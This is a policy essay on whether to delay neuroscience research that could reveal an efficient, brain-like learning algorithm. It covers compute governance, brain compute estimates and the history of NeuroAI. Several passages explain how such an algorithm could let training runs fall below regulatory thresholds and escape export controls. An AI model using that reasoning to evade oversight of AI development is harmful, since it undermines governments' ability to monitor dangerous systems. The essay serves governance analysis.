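# Slowing or Steering Brain-Inspired AI Research Before an Efficient Learning Algorithm Is Found

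## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Brain-inspired AI, or NeuroAI, is research that uses findings about brains to build artificial intelligence, or uses AI to model brains. Human brains learn language, tool use and common sense from far less data than the leading AI systems need, and perhaps with far less computation. Nobody yet knows how to write a program that learns as efficiently. Anyone who worked out how might be able to build very capable AI without the huge data centres that governments can now find, count and regulate.

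The proposal is to slow, reorder or partly withhold research that might reveal how brains learn so efficiently, for as long as limits on chips and data centres still work. Funders could shift money from some questions to others, researchers and journals could hold back a small class of results, and governments could attach conditions to grants. Most neuroscience, especially medical neuroscience, would continue as before. If it could not, the proposal would probably do too much harm to be worthwhile.

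Anyone who accepts the proposal has to accept four claims in a row:

1. An efficient learning algorithm, meaning a procedure for learning a lot from little data and computation, exists and somebody could find it.
2. Brain research is a plausible way to find it.
3. Finding it later is safer than finding it sooner.
4. Someone can influence the date.

The brain is the main evidence that an efficient learning algorithm exists to be found. It is less clear whether neuroscience would find it. Machine-learning engineers may discover the same algorithm without drawing on neuroscience, in which case restraint among neuroscientists would achieve nothing. Slowing research on learning without also slowing medical research is possible only if the two can be separated.

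Whether finding an efficient learning algorithm later would be safer depends on how far it would weaken control through computing power, and on whether brain-like AI would be safer than the alternatives. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to slow AI research as a whole to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. It reasons that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can gain time to prepare. The narrower claim about brain research is that a year gained before anyone finds an efficient algorithm is worth more than a year gained afterwards, because before then, limits on chips still constrain AI development.

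The proposal assumes that people can influence when an efficient learning algorithm is found. This claim has the most historical evidence to draw on, including what happened when governments restricted research funding, who pays for brain-inspired AI, and how well scientists and journals have withheld results. The persistent worry is displacement, in which restricted research moves to other countries, firms or funders, so that one country's restraint changes where the discovery happens but not when.

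### Learning algorithms, data and chips

A learning algorithm is the procedure by which a system changes itself in response to experience. During training, a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, predicts the next word of a text, compares the prediction with the real word, and slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the next prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The rule for making the adjustments is the learning algorithm, and the final numbers are what the system has learned. Someone who steals the numbers has one trained system, but someone who learns of a better rule can train as many systems as their computers allow, and the rule may be short enough to print in a journal article.

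Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill. If a child hears 20,000 words a day, to take an illustrative figure, they will have heard about 73 million by the age of ten. Developers train large language models on trillions of words, more than ten thousand times as many. The comparison is imperfect because the child also sees, touches and gets answers to questions, and because the model gains a working knowledge of subjects, such as tax law, that no ten-year-old has.

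*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) puts the energy used to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model, at over 1,000 megawatt-hours and the power of a human brain at about 20 watts. At that rate a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years, so training GPT-3 took nearly 300 times as much energy. The paper attributes part of the gap to the brain's algorithm and part to its hardware. Neurons fire rarely, and a circuit that is silent most of the time uses little power. Running the brain's algorithm on ordinary chips would therefore close only part of the gap. Regulators, however, track training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and nobody has a firm figure for the brain in FLOP.

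Another objection to the comparison is that animals are not born as blank slates, as Zador and colleagues point out. Evolution has shaped their neural circuits for over 500 million years, and newborns inherit the result. If that inheritance explains why children learn so efficiently, the child's 73 million words leave out most of the training, and the efficiency might come from a large amount of inherited structure rather than one simple rule. Such a structure would presumably be harder to discover than a rule, and much harder to communicate in a single paper.

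Compute governance means controlling AI development by monitoring or limiting advanced chips, data centres and large training runs. It is feasible because the inputs are scarce. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company with a de facto monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. The United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China in 2018, and Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that a watertight ban on a technology is exceedingly difficult if it needs no rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Frontier AI currently depends on chip factories and data centres, but AI that learned as efficiently as a child might not, which would make it much harder to ban.

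The classic successes of NeuroAI are convolutional networks, the image-recognition systems that grew out of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of cats, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward, as animals do. Zador and colleagues want the next step to be an "embodied Turing test". Researchers would build an artificial animal, as a robot or in simulation, and it would pass if its behaviour were indistinguishable from that of the living species. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They are betting that matching animals' perception and movement is most of the work of reaching human-level intelligence. If they are right, the discovery that the proposal is meant to guard against could come from a study of mice that looks nothing like research on human intelligence.

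### Differential technological development

The policy idea behind the proposal is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. Bostrom coined the term in the same 2002 paper. He thought people probably could not prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how fast technologies develop and possibly in what order. In biotechnology, that meant developing vaccines, sensors and diagnostics early and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

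Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote included superintelligence. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point, and that having it early would help with other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call superintelligence a protective technology, and he concludes that people may apply the label according to what they fear at the time.

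In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared routes to machine intelligence. One was whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary from an online reading group on the book, he thought emulation probably reduced the risk of the first transition to machine intelligence. But people trying to emulate a brain may learn enough to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows the brain's principles without copying anyone's brain, and he thought that would probably be bad. The summary also records an argument against any delay. Someone who considers only the interests of people now alive has a reason to want speed, because those people will die in the coming century and advanced technology might save some of them.

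The book also contains the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually develop all the basic technological capabilities. On that view, only the timing is uncertain. *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, the same group's notes on the preceding part of the book, lists inventions that perhaps came long after they became possible. For example, paper lanterns apparently flew on hot air before the year 200, but no balloon carried people until 1783. The compiler had not checked the examples, but they suggest that an invention that depends on an idea, as a learning algorithm does, can come very late without anybody trying to delay it.

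*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) aims to give the idea its first comprehensive academic statement. Most of its evidence that the idea can work comes from climate policy, where governments have deliberately advanced low-emission technologies before the market would have. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), uses a new name for essentially the same idea. It distinguishes technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it: defensive technologies, safety technologies and low-risk substitutes. The approach depends on being able to foresee what a technology will do and to shift its timing. The paper makes the modest claim that both are "sometimes viable". Sandbrink et al. have synthetic biology and AI in mind as future applications, for which the climate record is only an analogy.

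Slowing or steering this research can mean three different things, each requiring something different of scientists. One is to delay a risky technology. In brain research, probably the clearest candidate for delay is work on temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many earlier events led to a later result. Zador and colleagues write that the brain's looping circuits solve this problem very efficiently, that engineers have no efficient equivalent for such networks, and that uncovering the brain's mechanism could make AI cheaper to run.

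Research on innate social drives could lead to a protective technology. If scientists understood the circuits behind sympathy or guilt well enough to write them as code, developers could try to build something similar into an AI. Extra money for this research might help even if research on learning continued at full speed.

One can change the order in which two technologies arrive by speeding up the preferred one. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) proposed doing this so that emulation arrives before neuromorphic AI. He agreed with Bostrom that neuromorphic AI is the least safe route, because it would be messy, hard to align with human values, and without the compassion that a copy of a decent person would have. Eth argued that neuromorphic AI needs a conceptual understanding of the brain, whereas emulation needs fine detail, down to what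 happens inside synapses. He therefore wanted more work on nanoscale neural probes, which could record that detail in a living brain. He partly concedes that the plan has a weakness, since better probes help neuroscience generally and so also bring neuromorphic AI closer. The plan works only if they bring emulation closer by more.

Nielsen doubts that people can agree on which technologies count as protective, and this objection applies to all three moves. Well-informed people have told him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, because they could help humans keep up with AI. Others have told him that they are obviously offensive, because companies or governments could use them to influence people. Connectomics, the mapping of how the neurons in a brain connect to one another, seems just as hard to classify. Emulation would need such maps, but Zador and colleagues also want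 them as part of a roadmap for designing AI. Connectomics is therefore dual-use research, meaning that its results can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Nielsen does not give up on the idea of favoring protective technologies. He asks for repeated assessments by independent people, and he thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans, since an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as most people fit locks that would not stop a determined burglar.

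### The learning and steering subsystems

The sorting would be much easier if Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, were right about the brain. His *Two subsystems*, part of a series he began publishing in 2022 and revised in 2026, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. In his account, the learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. He holds that it learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are more or less random early in life and become useful only through experience. The steering subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies what its circuits do. Some of these circuits produce reflexes directly. Others send reward signals that train the learning subsystem, which is how similar learning machinery can lead a squirrel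 to bury nuts and a human to seek status.

Byrnes is concerned with brain-like general AI, a hypothetical AI with human-level general ability that learns and decides by the same main principles as the human brain. Its programmers would have to write a reward function, the rule that sets how good or bad each outcome is for the system. They could copy the brain's learning subsystem and then reward the machine for raising a company's bank balance. The machine would be as clever as a person but would have no innate kindness unless someone had worked out how human social instincts operate and persuaded the developers to include them. On this view, it is mostly dangerous to understand the learning subsystem early and mostly useful to understand the steering subsystem.

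The hypothesis is contested. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a researcher who had been working on a related idea since 2016 calls it a "remarkable synthesis". In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the inventor Jeff Hawkins as likely supporters of its central claim. Byrnes expects strong disagreement from most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, and from cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum, who think evolution builds much specific knowledge into the cortex. If they are right, the dangerous half is harder to separate from the useful half, and a funder could not simply draw the line between the cortex and the brainstem.

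### Who has raised the question

Byrnes comes closest to making the proposal. He treats brain-like AI as a threat to prepare for and expects a superintelligent version in 5 to 25 years, though he adds that it could take more or less time. Replying to a reader of his series, he wrote that he hoped the details of the cortex's algorithm would be the last thing anyone worked out about the brain, because they would help greatly in building general AI but only slightly in making it safe. He did not think he could slow the field, but he planned to set an example by saying as little about the subject as he could.

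The same worry has come up on AI safety forums about safety researchers themselves. One contributor, who was openly unsure of the answer, asked whether people with a neuroscience background should explain the brain to AI researchers, since more of the listeners could use the knowledge to build stronger systems than to make them safe. Someone suggested in reply, as a compromise, that a person who discovers a powerful design can keep quiet about what it is good for, tell colleagues who work on safety, and study how to make it safe.

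By contrast, NeuroAI's advocates want to speed this research up. Zador and his 26 co-authors, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, call for large investments to accelerate AI and for a new generation of researchers at home in both neuroscience and AI. They regret that funders have paid for neuroscience training mainly to improve health and to understand the brain for its own sake. They suggest that this separation between the fields may be why decades passed between Hubel and Wiesel's discoveries and the use of convolutional networks in modern machine learning. A supporter of the proposal would welcome another delay that long, but the delay also means that the most important finding may already be published and not yet noticed by AI engineers.

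## How a cheap learning algorithm would weaken control through computing power

Governments control AI through hardware mainly by restricting who can buy the most powerful chips and by placing legal duties on developers who train models with very large amounts of computation. Both methods depend on dangerous systems needing many chips to train.

### What the current rules count

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of its most powerful AI chips to China, on terms that it has changed several times. The controls can work even if some chips get through, because training a large model can take thousands of them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the final training run of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, at about 30.8 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 3,500 chips running for a year. Sixty smuggled chips would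 fall far short of that. If a more efficient learning algorithm made sixty chips enough, customs officers would have to catch almost every shipment.

The legal thresholds are measured in FLOP. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

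These laws single out a few developers for regulators to watch, but they don't forbid anyone to train a model. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of what it can do or how many people use it, but someone has to notice the model first.

### One human lifetime of computation

The brain gives a rough idea of how far below these lines an efficient learner might fall. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the answer. The one he trusts most is based on how many signals pass between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the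 effect of each signal, matching the brain would take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, which he warns may be very hard to create.

In 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, so one chip running at that speed would take the same 32 years. Real training runs fall well short of the peak. The table uses an assumed speed of half the peak and, purely for illustration, a rental price of $2 an hour per chip. A GPU-year is one such chip running for a year.

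| Brain estimate (FLOP per second) | FLOP in 10^9 seconds | Compared with the EU's 10^25 | Compared with California's and New York's 10^26 | H100 GPU-years | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (low) | 10^22 | one thousandth | one ten-thousandth | 0.6 | $11,000 |
| 10^15 (central) | 10^24 | one tenth | one hundredth | 63 | $1.1 million |
| 10^17 (high) | 10^26 | ten times | equal | 6,300 | $110 million |

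On the low estimate, a graduate student with a small grant could pay for the run. On the central estimate, a start-up could finish it in three months with about 250 chips, and no law would classify the start-up as a frontier developer based on compute. On the high estimate, the run would use ten times the compute of the European threshold, and export controls would still matter a great deal. Carlsmith also gives a probability of just under 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP per second. A lifetime at that rate is 10^30 FLOP, far more than any training run so far has used.

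The calculation probably underestimates how much computation an efficient learner would need. Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to perform tasks as well as a brain, not to learn them. Multiplying by a lifetime assumes that the machine learns as it goes, as people do, with no extra computation. It also leaves out whatever newborns inherit, which programmers might have to find by trial and error, using much more computation. And 10^24 FLOP is the estimate for someone who already has the algorithm, while its inventor would also use computation on failed attempts.

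### Whether one gaming card could be enough

Byrnes thinks the figure is much lower. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave 75% odds that one high-end gaming PC of the time could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. His example PC has an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card that performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second.

He starts from Carlsmith's count of signals but assumes 10^14 synapses rather than 10^15, and 1 FLOP per signal rather than up to 100, which lowers the estimate for the brain to between 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP per second. He then argues that simulating neurons is a wasteful way to do what they do. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. By analogy, he thinks a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could save perhaps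 another factor of 100. He therefore regards 10^14 FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound.

Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. For today's language models, he cites an estimate that the equivalent ratio of training to running computation is several hundred million. If brain-like AI had the human ratio, people could train it, as well as run it, on hardware that nobody can trace.

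Whether a single card could do the training depends on Byrnes's 100-fold reduction in the estimate of the brain's useful computation, for which he says he gives no justification. Without the reduction, his upper bound of 10^14 FLOP per second comes to 10^23 FLOP over a billion seconds, which would take the card 38 years. Carlsmith's lowest estimate would take nearly four years. For the card to finish within a year, the brain's useful computation would have to be about 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per second or less, roughly a quarter of Carlsmith's lowest estimate. With the reduction, it falls to between 10^11 and 10^12 FLOP per second, and the card would finish in two weeks to five months.

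In 2025 Byrnes restated the claim as a guess that training a human-level AI from scratch would take a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his guess implies about 2 × 10^22, which a brain doing 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second would perform in about 30 years. One gaming card would need more than seven years for that much computation, but ten H100s at half speed would need about six and a half weeks and cost around $22,000 to rent. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s. Neither one gaming card nor ten rented H100s would stand out to a regulator.

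Readers objected to how Byrnes's 2023 essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, estimated the hardware needed. One pointed out that graphics chips reach their top speed only when they multiply large, full grids of numbers, whereas the brain's connections are sparse. This reader argued that a chip would therefore spend most of its time waiting for data from memory, and that running a brain-sized model would take about 100 gaming graphics cards. Another reader, an engineer who works on AI chips, estimated that storing the brain's connections would take 68 terabytes of memory, or about 960 data-centre chips costing some $24 million. Byrnes replied that a programmer need not build one artificial neuron for each real one, just as a laptop can do arithmetic without imitating a calculator.

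Nobody can settle that argument without knowing the algorithm. If the critics are right, the case for control is somewhat stronger, because sellers and cloud companies could report a purchase of a thousand data-centre chips. But that purchase would still be small by industry standards, and a FLOP threshold might miss it because chips that spend most of their time waiting for memory perform few operations.

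Byrnes also thinks that once the algorithm is discovered, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligent system, and that the approach might go from looking irrelevant to being superhuman in two years or less. If so, knowing where the giant data centres are would be only slightly useful.

Some readers doubted that such a leap is possible. Several rival designs for language models have roughly matched the standard one without clearly beating it, which may mean that most of the gains come from scale. Byrnes mainly answers this doubt by pointing to the human cortex, but the cortex is weak evidence that the algorithm is simple enough for a small group to find and finish in a couple of years. Another reader hoped that a machine that learns for itself will learn badly before it learns well, which would give people some warning. A third asked whether a very different algorithm would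 run well on today's chips. If it needed new hardware, governments would have a new bottleneck to control.

### The largest developers would benefit too

A company that can afford 10^26 FLOP could pay for a hundred lifetimes of learning, and would presumably get a much stronger system than a start-up that can afford only one. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model the relationship between spending and performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)). Here i is the money spent on training compute, f_h is the number of operations that money buys, and f_a is the performance those operations produce. Better chips raise f_h, and better algorithms raise f_a. Either improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, which they call the access effect, and lets a given budget buy more performance, which they call the performance effect.

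Their example of the access effect is an image classifier that reaches 93% accuracy on a standard set of photographs. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The leading developers raised their spending over a similar period, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. By this account, the biggest spenders reach each new ability first, including the dangerous ones, and a government that watches the biggest data centres will learn of them early. The leaders could then use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them.

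This answers much of the worry about wide access, but not where the harm depends on what a weaker system can do, however strong the best one is. Pilz and colleagues give the example of biotechnology, where even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one. They also consider AI that its developers cannot control. A responsible company might recognise the danger and decline to deploy such a system, but more people can build one as training gets cheaper, and a joint pause works only while few people can.

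The leaders' advantage also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have barely improved them since. If planning some kinds of attack has a similar ceiling, a start-up's system could be as dangerous as the market leader's. Byrnes adds that the owners of the strongest systems may not use them to protect everyone else. As an analogy, he points out that the world's many clever people and powerful institutions have not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

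Much depends on how long the leaders have before others catch up. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) collects three estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance. They range from roughly three to four times a year. At three times a year, a thousandfold saving takes a little over six years. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for limits on AI, estimates how quickly the compute that later developers need to match an existing model falls. Its figure is 60 times a year, or 16 times using the median, so a thousandfold saving would take about 20 to 30 months. One reader objected in a comment that the result depends heavily on a few inefficient models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which later developers can easily improve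 on.

A single published algorithm that cut the computing power needed by a factor of a thousand would reduce those years to the time it takes to read the paper and write the code. Defenders would lose most of their warning time. The formal model also assumes that everyone gets each improvement at once, which Pilz and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Companies have become secretive about their methods, so a large developer might keep a discovery to itself for a while, whereas a university laboratory would normally publish it.

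These rates also weaken the case for the proposal. If efficiency triples each year, a system that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in about two years, even without a breakthrough. Legislators will have to lower or replace fixed thresholds whatever happens in brain research, so slowing that research would protect thresholds that are already becoming less effective.

### Whether finding the algorithm takes large experiments

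If finding the algorithm takes as many chips as training a frontier model, the existing limits on chips already slow the search, and restraint by neuroscientists adds less. The best evidence on whether it does comes from language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed one important innovation at a time in small experiments and measured how much worse the system became. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. From the wider literature, they estimated that the remaining innovations accounted for another factor of less than 10. Together these explain a factor of less than 100, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

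*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of its own work, attributes most of the gains to innovations whose savings grow with the amount of compute a developer uses. Such an innovation may show little benefit on a few chips but a large one on thousands, so a researcher with a small budget could test it and discard it. Epoch AI also found that the innovations that most helped DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers worked under export controls, were ones that work best at large scale. The model's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, less than a tenth of Llama's.

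Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this pattern as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress without limiting compute will not work, presumably because known algorithms become more effective as compute grows, even if nobody invents new ones. The proposal to slow or steer brain-inspired research is meant for a period when limits on chips hold, so this objection applies only if those limits fail.

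However, the evidence has a large gap, because all of it comes from systems that need enormous amounts of text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that what people call algorithmic progress also includes better data. In July 2026 Byrnes argued that language models have kept improving for so long because they depend on data and compute, and that brain-like AI would not share that dependence. He thinks researchers are most likely to find the new approach by experimenting with toy models. This view has some merit, because an algorithm whose main advantage is learning a lot from little data should show that advantage in a small test.

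A new learning rule could be tested with little computation. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, against about 86 billion in a human. On the crude assumption that computation scales with neurons, Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain gives about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per second for a mouse. Over a two-year life, that comes to about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, which the gaming card could perform in a week. A researcher who found the rule by which mice learn could show that it worked without using enough electricity to attract attention. The same rule might not reach human-level ability, and testing that would take larger runs.

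Discovery also takes many attempts. Suppose that finding the algorithm took a thousand experiments, each using as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. At the rental price used above, they would cost about $1.1 billion on Carlsmith's central estimate and about $11 million on his low estimate. At the higher cost, chip limits would do much to slow the discovery but very little to slow its spread, because the first group pays for a thousand runs and everyone who copies it pays for one. This case gives the strongest reason to value a year before the discovery more than a year after it. At the lower cost, chip limits would barely slow the search, so only restraint among researchers could, and far more researchers would have to be persuaded.

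Chip limits might even speed up the search for an efficient learning algorithm. One reader of Byrnes argued that if governments capped the size of training runs, companies would look for better algorithms instead. DeepSeek's efficiency gains are consistent with this argument, although nobody knows whether its engineers would have made them without chip limits.

### What delay would cost and what the time is for

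An efficient algorithm would also have large benefits. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 63 GPU-years use around 390 megawatt-hours. A run at the Californian threshold on the same chips uses a hundred times as much. People would train more models, which would use up some of the saving, but those models would be useful. People who work with little data, such as doctors studying rare diseases and speakers of languages with few written texts, would gain most. Pilz and colleagues expect individuals and small research groups that can train capable models to find uses that companies overlook, because these groups have wider interests. Delay would also be dangerous because only the few firms that can afford the best AI would control it.

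Delay may also make the eventual discovery more abrupt. If the number of chips keeps growing while the algorithm remains undiscovered, whoever finds it can run it on far more hardware. AI researchers call this a compute overhang, and in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave it as a reason to prefer that general AI arrive sooner. Byrnes replies that if a gaming PC is enough, the overhang already exists and waiting makes little difference. His reply holds if his estimate of the brain's computing power is right. At Carlsmith's central or high estimate, each run would take tens or thousands of GPU-years, so a growing stock of chips would matter. Supporters of delay would then also need to support limits on chip production.

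Supporters want the extra time mainly for work on safety. Byrnes wants researchers to work out how to give brain-like AI acceptable motives and how to test it in isolation before anyone builds it, because he expects little time for either afterwards. Pilz and colleagues want governments to learn from the leading developers which abilities are dangerous, and to tighten control over the physical things an attacker needs. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests. Screening works equally well whether a customer's AI came from a data centre or a home computer, so it would still be useful after compute thresholds had stopped working.

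## Whether the algorithm would come from neuroscience or machine learning

If neuroscientists held back, they would delay the algorithm only when their work would otherwise have led to it. Machine-learning engineers also want systems that learn from less data, because training is expensive, and the proposal would leave them free to keep looking for a way to build them.

### A model with two routes

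An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters which field the algorithm would come from. Suppose neuroscience leads to the algorithm at a constant rate of n per year and machine learning at a constant rate of m per year, and neither affects the other. A rate of 0.02 is roughly a 2% chance in any one year. The probability that somebody finds the algorithm within T years is 1 − e^(−(n+m)T), and the average wait is 1/(n+m) years.

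| Neuroscience rate (n) | Machine-learning rate (m) | Chance of discovery within ten years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 55% | 12.5 years |
| 0.01 (halved) | 0.06 | 50% | 14.3 years |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 55% | 12.5 years |
| 0.03 (halved) | 0.02 | 39% | 20 years |

If machine learning is the more likely source, halving relevant neuroscience research worldwide lowers the chance of finding the algorithm within ten years by only five percentage points, and even ending that research would leave a 45% chance. If neuroscience is the more likely source, halving the research lowers the chance by sixteen points and adds seven and a half years to the average wait. Someone who gives the two cases equal odds should expect halving the research to lower the chance from 55% to about 45%. Not knowing the source is therefore not enough reason to reject the proposal.

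The two routes affect each other. Suppose a third of machine learning's 0.06 depends on engineers picking up new findings about the brain. Halving neuroscience research would then also lower machine learning's figure by 0.01, and the ten-year chance would fall to 45% rather than 50%. Time lags would weaken the effect of a cut. If half of neuroscience's chance rests on results already published, halving new research removes only a quarter of that chance. Where neuroscience is the more likely source, the ten-year chance would then fall to 48% instead of 39%.

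The history of neuroscience and machine learning offers some evidence on both points, because it shows how often engineers took an idea from the brain and how long they took to use it.

### Which way the ideas travelled

The architecture of convolutional networks is the clearest example of machine learning borrowing from neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a small region. Around 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network that alternated layers of the two kinds of cell. At the end of the 1980s Yann LeCun trained similar networks to read handwritten digits, using a learning rule that did not come from neuroscience.

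That rule was backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's error and uses calculus to determine how much each connection contributed to it. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the core method in 1970 as a way to analyse rounding errors in computer programs. Paul Werbos later applied it to neural networks, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. In 1989 Francis Crick objected that real neurons have no obvious way to send errors backwards, and researchers have since looked for something in the cortex that approximates the method. The idea went from mathematics to machine learning to neuroscience. This case matters most for the proposal because backpropagation is a learning algorithm and trains nearly every large AI system today.

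In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning from psychologists' models of how an animal comes to expect food when it hears a bell, rather than from studies of neurons. The learner corrects each prediction using the next one, without waiting for the final outcome. The correction is proportional to an error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). Here V(s) is the total reward the learner expects from its present situation, r is the reward just received, V(s′) is the total it expects from the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less.

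In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice after a signal. At first the neurons fired when the juice came. After training they fired at the signal instead, and they went quiet if the juice failed to arrive. Theorists including Peter Dayan, Read Montague and Terrence Sejnowski recognised this pattern as δ, the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. Zador and colleagues credit both animal behaviour and neural activity with inspiring reinforcement learning, but the algorithm came before these recordings, which favours behaviour as the inspiration. A policy aimed at research on brain circuits would have missed the algorithm, because its discovery did not depend on neural recordings.

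Experience replay comes closest to what supporters of the proposal fear, because it lets a system learn more from less data by storing its past steps and training on them repeatedly. Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist, proposed it in 1992. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that had fired together while the rat explored fired together again while it slept. In 2013 DeepMind combined replay with reinforcement learning in a system that learned Atari games from the screen. Adam Marblestone, whose essay in Asterisk is a main source for the optimistic view of neuroscience, calls the Atari system partly a digital echo of the hippocampus and of dopamine. DeepMind's chief executive gave talks about a systems-neuroscience approach to general AI, so the brain may well have encouraged the team to choose replay, but engineers already had the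 technique.

In newer examples, too, the machine-learning method tends to come first. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) lists ideas inspired by neuroscience that have become concrete in reinforcement learning. One is a distributional code for value, in which different dopamine neurons encode different predictions of reward. DeepMind researchers published the distributional method in 2017, then looked for the code in the dopamine neurons of mice and reported finding it in 2020. Another is the successor representation, which records the situations that tend to follow the present one. Dayan proposed it as a machine-learning method in 1993, more than twenty years before neuroscientists made it a leading account of the hippocampus.

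The transformer is the design behind today's large language models, and Zador has described the brain's influence on it in different ways. His 2022 paper called attention, the transformer's central operation, "loosely inspired" by attention in the brain. In an interview published as *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), he called transformers "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI". *NeuroAI and Beyond* again lists attention as an idea AI took from neuroscience, on the grounds that the cortex also gives more processing to what is relevant.

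The history supports his 2024 view. In *The promise of NeuroAI*, Murray traces an attention-like mechanism to 1998, when neuroscientists modeled how striking features of a picture stand out. Neuroscientists cited the model widely, but most machine-learning researchers ignored it. In 2014, computer scientists working on translation were using programs that squeezed each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, which was too short for long sentences. They changed the program to use every word of the original, weighted by its relevance to the next word of the translation. According to Murray, they took nothing from the 1998 model. The transformer's inventors then discarded recurrence, the looping connections that earlier language networks shared with the brain, and the results improved.

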